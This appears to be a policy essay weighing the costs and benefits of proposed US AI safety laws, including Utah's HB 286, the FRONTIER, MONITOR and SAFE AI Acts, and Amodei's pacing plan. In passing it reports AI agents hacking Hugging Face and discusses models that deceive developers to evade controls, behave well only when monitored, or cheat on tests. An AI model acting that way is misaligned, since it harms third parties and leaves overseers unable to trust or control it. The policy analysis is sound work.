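Incident reporting requires developers to tell a government office when a model does something dangerous. A Utah bill, HB 286, would have given large developers 15 days to do so, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The main cost is staff time. The reports would also be useful for problems much smaller than a catastrophe. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked another technology company, Hugging Face, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Prompt reports of such incidents could help other companies protect themselves. At a cost of $20 million a year, reporting pays for itself if it prevents one cyberattack a year that would have caused $20 million in damage, so it can be worthwhile even if there is no risk of catastrophe.

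The usefulness of incident reporting depends a lot on what counts as an incident. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares state laws with a federal draft, the Great American AI Act. Unlike the state laws, the draft would require companies to report incidents even if they caused no actual harm, so near misses would count. But the draft leaves out cases in which a model deceives its developers to evade their controls, and those cases would probably reveal the most about the danger of losing control of AI.

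Whistleblower protection lets employees report dangers without losing their jobs, and HB 286 would also have given them a right to sue. Such protection leads to some legal disputes, and an employee might reveal trade secrets, though a law can limit this by protecting only reports to regulators. The protection also helps employees expose fraud or careless handling of personal data. It costs around $10 million a year, so it is probably worthwhile at any level of catastrophic risk.

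Even these modest measures are controversial. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, and the bill died in that chamber. But some opponents of heavy regulation accept disclosure rules. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* proposes that the biggest developers publish how they test for and reduce risks, while courts deal with any harm under existing law. It wouldn't regulate development, and it would block several kinds of state AI law for three years.

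### Testing and research

The $3 billion guessed for outside testing works out to $300 million a year, more than three times what Britain's AI Security Institute had in 2025/26. Tests for dangerous abilities can also find ordinary faults, such as leaking customers' data or writing insecure code. If those benefits were worth half the cost, the break-even risk would fall from about 1 in 2,200 to about 1 in 4,300.

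How much a law would add depends on what companies already do. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the heads of the largest AI companies signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026 that mostly relies on voluntary measures, including outside audits. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House group, the SI Force, has since given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz notes that the major companies already test their models before release, and doubts that tests or audits have any "teeth". If a law only makes companies repeat tests they already run, it will remove much less than 1% of the risk. A law could do more by giving testers better access or requiring companies to act on bad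 results.

Safety research is easier to scale down than the other measures. If the first $1 billion achieved half as much as the full $10 billion, it would break even at a risk of about 1 in 3,200 instead of 1 in 650. Research into making models more reliable has obvious commercial value, so public money does more good funding broadly useful research that no company would profit from.

### Licensing and pacing

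Under a licensing system, the government has to approve an advanced model before its developer can release it. The main cost is delay. If AI adds half a percentage point a year to growth in a $30 trillion economy, and licensing delays those gains by a month, people lose about $12.5 billion a year, or $125 billion over the decade. If AI would instead raise growth from 2% to 10%, the same delay costs 16 times as much, and the break-even risk rises from 0.2% to about 3%. Licensing could also keep faulty or easily misused products from reaching millions of users, but it would have to prevent a lot of ordinary harm to justify costs that large.

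A badly staffed licensing agency could cause most of this delay without making anyone much safer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a licensing requirement run by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, would have real force only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every major release. It adds that because there are only about five leading developers, the government might be able to do the assessments itself, faster and more independently than private assessors.

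Enforced pacing limits how fast companies may make AI more capable. The table's cost of $75 billion a year assumes that AI's benefits arrive six months late on average throughout the decade. Schools, workers and regulators would have more time to adapt, but this is hard to value, and some of them would rather have the better AI sooner. The case for pacing therefore depends more on catastrophic risk than the case for any other measure here. It also depends on whether the delay leads to better safety work. If pacing removed only 2% of the risk instead of 20%, the risk would have to be about 6% for pacing to break even.

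### Amodei's plan and the three bills

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it, and isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll. The essay calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, and proposes a five-part law.

Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the laws Amodei is calling for. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would report serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, and regulators could block a model's training, internal use or release. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar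 to an employee's. Companies could not use a much more capable model to help develop its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. Regulators could also stop companies from training or deploying models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, though the essay doesn't propose values for those thresholds.

The three bills in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, but Hashim and colleagues describe large differences between them:

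- The FRONTIER Act, in Representative Lori Trahan's revised version, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Independent organisations would check the companies. The original version from July also required companies to report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to Kyler's *Reining in AI is a world-wide effort* (2026).
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system, also using independent organisations, and no developer could release an advanced model without approval.
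- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft and the only one of the three with a Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside companies and require models to meet government safety standards. CAISI could limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people.

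The next table shows when each measure seems worthwhile, taking its other benefits into account. The entries are judgements, and someone with different guesses about costs or effectiveness could reasonably change several of them.

| Measure | Risk of 1 in 100 | Risk of 1 in 1,000 | Risk of 1 in 1,000,000 | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Yes | Yes | Yes, for its other benefits | Amodei's plan; FRONTIER (July version) |
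| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | Yes, for its other benefits | FRONTIER (July version) |
| Outside testing | Yes | Yes | Only tests that also find ordinary faults | Amodei's plan; all three bills |
| Safety research | Yes, $10 billion or more | Yes, but probably less than $10 billion | A small programme, mainly for reliability | Amodei's plan exempts it from the waiting period |
| Licensing before release | Yes | Only if the average delay is under about two weeks | No | MONITOR; the other bills and Amodei's plan include a power to block models |
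| Enforced pacing | Probably | No | No | Amodei's plan; SAFE |

A power to block a model in an emergency is much less burdensome than a licence for every release, because a government that sees no emergency never has to use it. A sceptic who puts the risk at 1 in 1,000 could therefore accept the FRONTIER Act and still oppose the MONITOR Act. The SAFE AI Act is harder to classify because it allows CAISI to limit the pace of development but doesn't say how strictly. Amodei's waiting period would apply from the start, so it makes sense only to people who already think the risk is fairly high.

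Some critics think even Amodei's plan is too weak. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the nonprofit CivAI, says it wouldn't stop AI progress from "dramatically accelerating", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced development until federal rules are in place.

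A different weakness of the SAFE AI Act is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Assuming these measures would remove a tenth of the risk, the delay would cost about $97 billion in lost protection at a risk of 1 in 100 per decade, but only about $10 million at 1 in 1,000,000.

### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture means that regulation serves the companies it is supposed to control. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that capture is a predictable result of regulation. A few large companies each have a lot to gain from a favourable rule, while millions of consumers each have little to lose, so the companies lobby harder.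 Regulators can be captured without bribes if they depend on the industry for expertise or hope to work there later.

Trump made a similar point in September, asking when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Stigler's theory suggests that they welcome rules that hurt their rivals more than themselves. If complying with a law costs every company $20 million a year, that is 4% of revenue for a company that brings in $500 million, but only 0.04% for one that brings in $50 billion.

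Amodei's plan addresses part of this charge. The rules would cover only frontier companies, not small ones. States could pass stricter laws, and companies that complied would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness. A waiting period also hurts the leading company most, since its rivals can use the time to catch up. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called Anthropic's own six-week delay in training its next model "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

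But exempting small companies doesn't help one that is trying to become a frontier company. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) also points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI likes much of the plan but doubts that Anthropic will fight for it. He says the only federal bill that Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted was an industry draft that would override some state laws and let the government block models only when catastrophic harm was imminent.

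Sacks suspects Anthropic of wanting rules that are too strict for others, and Bullock suspects it of wanting lenient rules for itself. These suspicions are reasons to check who writes the tests and who chooses and pays the testers. They don't show that the plan's measures are bad, because a company can profit from a rule that also makes people safer.

Regulatory capture matters more if the risk is low, because the safety benefit that offsets the lost competition is smaller. If licensing cost consumers another $125 billion through higher prices and fewer new products, its break-even risk would double to about 1 in 250. Capture can also make a high risk worse. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project warn that companies might "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

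### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

Narayanan and Kapoor think safety-oriented reasoning can do harm even before it leads to any rules. In the 2026 preface to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a culture of quoting probabilities of doom reflects a narrow view of safety and is "actively counterproductive" to a broader one. They want a "big tent" safety movement.

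One version of this worry is that people who hear about extinction will care less about harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online survey experiments, they showed 10,800 participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. People were also much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential risk.

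This is good evidence against the idea that when the public worries more about one danger, it worries less about another. It is weaker evidence about governments, whose time is limited. When AI leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026, the House of Representatives had one week left before a break that lasted until after the midterm elections. A few headlines also can't show what years of news coverage might do, or how funders would divide their grants.

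A federal law on catastrophic risk could harm other AI policy more directly by overriding state laws. In Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator behind HB 286, suggests that Congress should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines while states keep control over deepfakes, fraud and children's safety. Matt Schruers, the industry's representative on the panel, replied that inconsistent state rules are especially expensive for small businesses. Both concerns are reasonable, and a law could largely address both by setting one national standard for frontier models and leaving other uses of AI to the states. The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own rules on audits and incident reports, though it exempted rules that protect minors. Trahan's revision would leave in place state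 laws that are more protective, and neither of the other two bills would override them.

### Concentrated power

Restrictions can also concentrate control of AI. If only a few companies can afford to comply, they may gain economic and political power that nobody voted for. Government control also has dangers. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who would have the power to shut it down. An agency that can block any model could favour a president's allies or keep the best systems for the government's own use.

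The possibility that licensing will enable an abuse of power matters more if the catastrophic risk from AI is low. Suppose licensing removes a tenth of the AI risk but creates a 1 in 10,000 chance over ten years of an equally terrible abuse of power. If the AI risk is 1 in 100, licensing removes ten times as much risk as it creates. At 1 in 1,000, it removes as much as it creates, and at 1 in 1,000,000, it creates a thousand times as much as it removes. The chance of abuse is as much a guess as the chance of an AI catastrophe.

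This argument is weaker if the government already has similar power without a clear law behind it. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. A statute can require published criteria, give companies a right of appeal and make emergency orders expire, none of which an informal system guarantees.

Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed using licences to limit corporate power. Under her framework, companies could own AI systems or the infrastructure that runs them, but not both, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Their boards would include representatives of workers and the public. But companies worth at least $1 billion would need Congress's approval to operate, so the framework would limit private power partly by giving politicians much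 more power.

### Safety without extinction

AI safety may not need existential risk as its main justification. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) argues that treating AI safety as inseparable from existential risk could exclude researchers with other concerns, mislead the public about what safety work involves, and make people who doubt predictions of extinction resist safety measures in general. It favors building on the engineering that made aircraft and medicines safer.

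To find out what safety researchers study, one review of AI safety research searched two academic databases for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and added others by following citations from 11 influential papers. It narrowed 2,783 results to 383 and sorted the risks they covered into eight types. The most common was noisy or unusual data, which can make a system misinterpret its input. Other papers dealt with deliberate attacks, poor monitoring, and robots or software agents that try dangerous actions while learning.

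The review shows that a lot of safety work is useful whatever the chance of extinction. It is weaker evidence about the field as a whole, because the search favoured peer-reviewed papers, left out the online forums where many people discuss existential risk, and ended in November 2023. Of the eight types of risk in the sample, the least common was undesirable behaviour, which is also the closest to the fear of losing control. It includes research on whether an AI would let people correct it and what happens when it can change its own code.

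A broader movement could therefore win more support for safety and still neglect the worst danger. A sceptic and a pessimist can both back research that stops a medical system from misreading an unusual scan, and both can want companies to report failures. They have less reason to agree about research on models that behave well only when they detect that they are being monitored. This research matters for ordinary products too, since a model that cheats on its tests may do poor work for customers. But a sceptic might leave the research to companies, while someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 in 100 has good reason to spend public money on it, even if customers never notice a difference.
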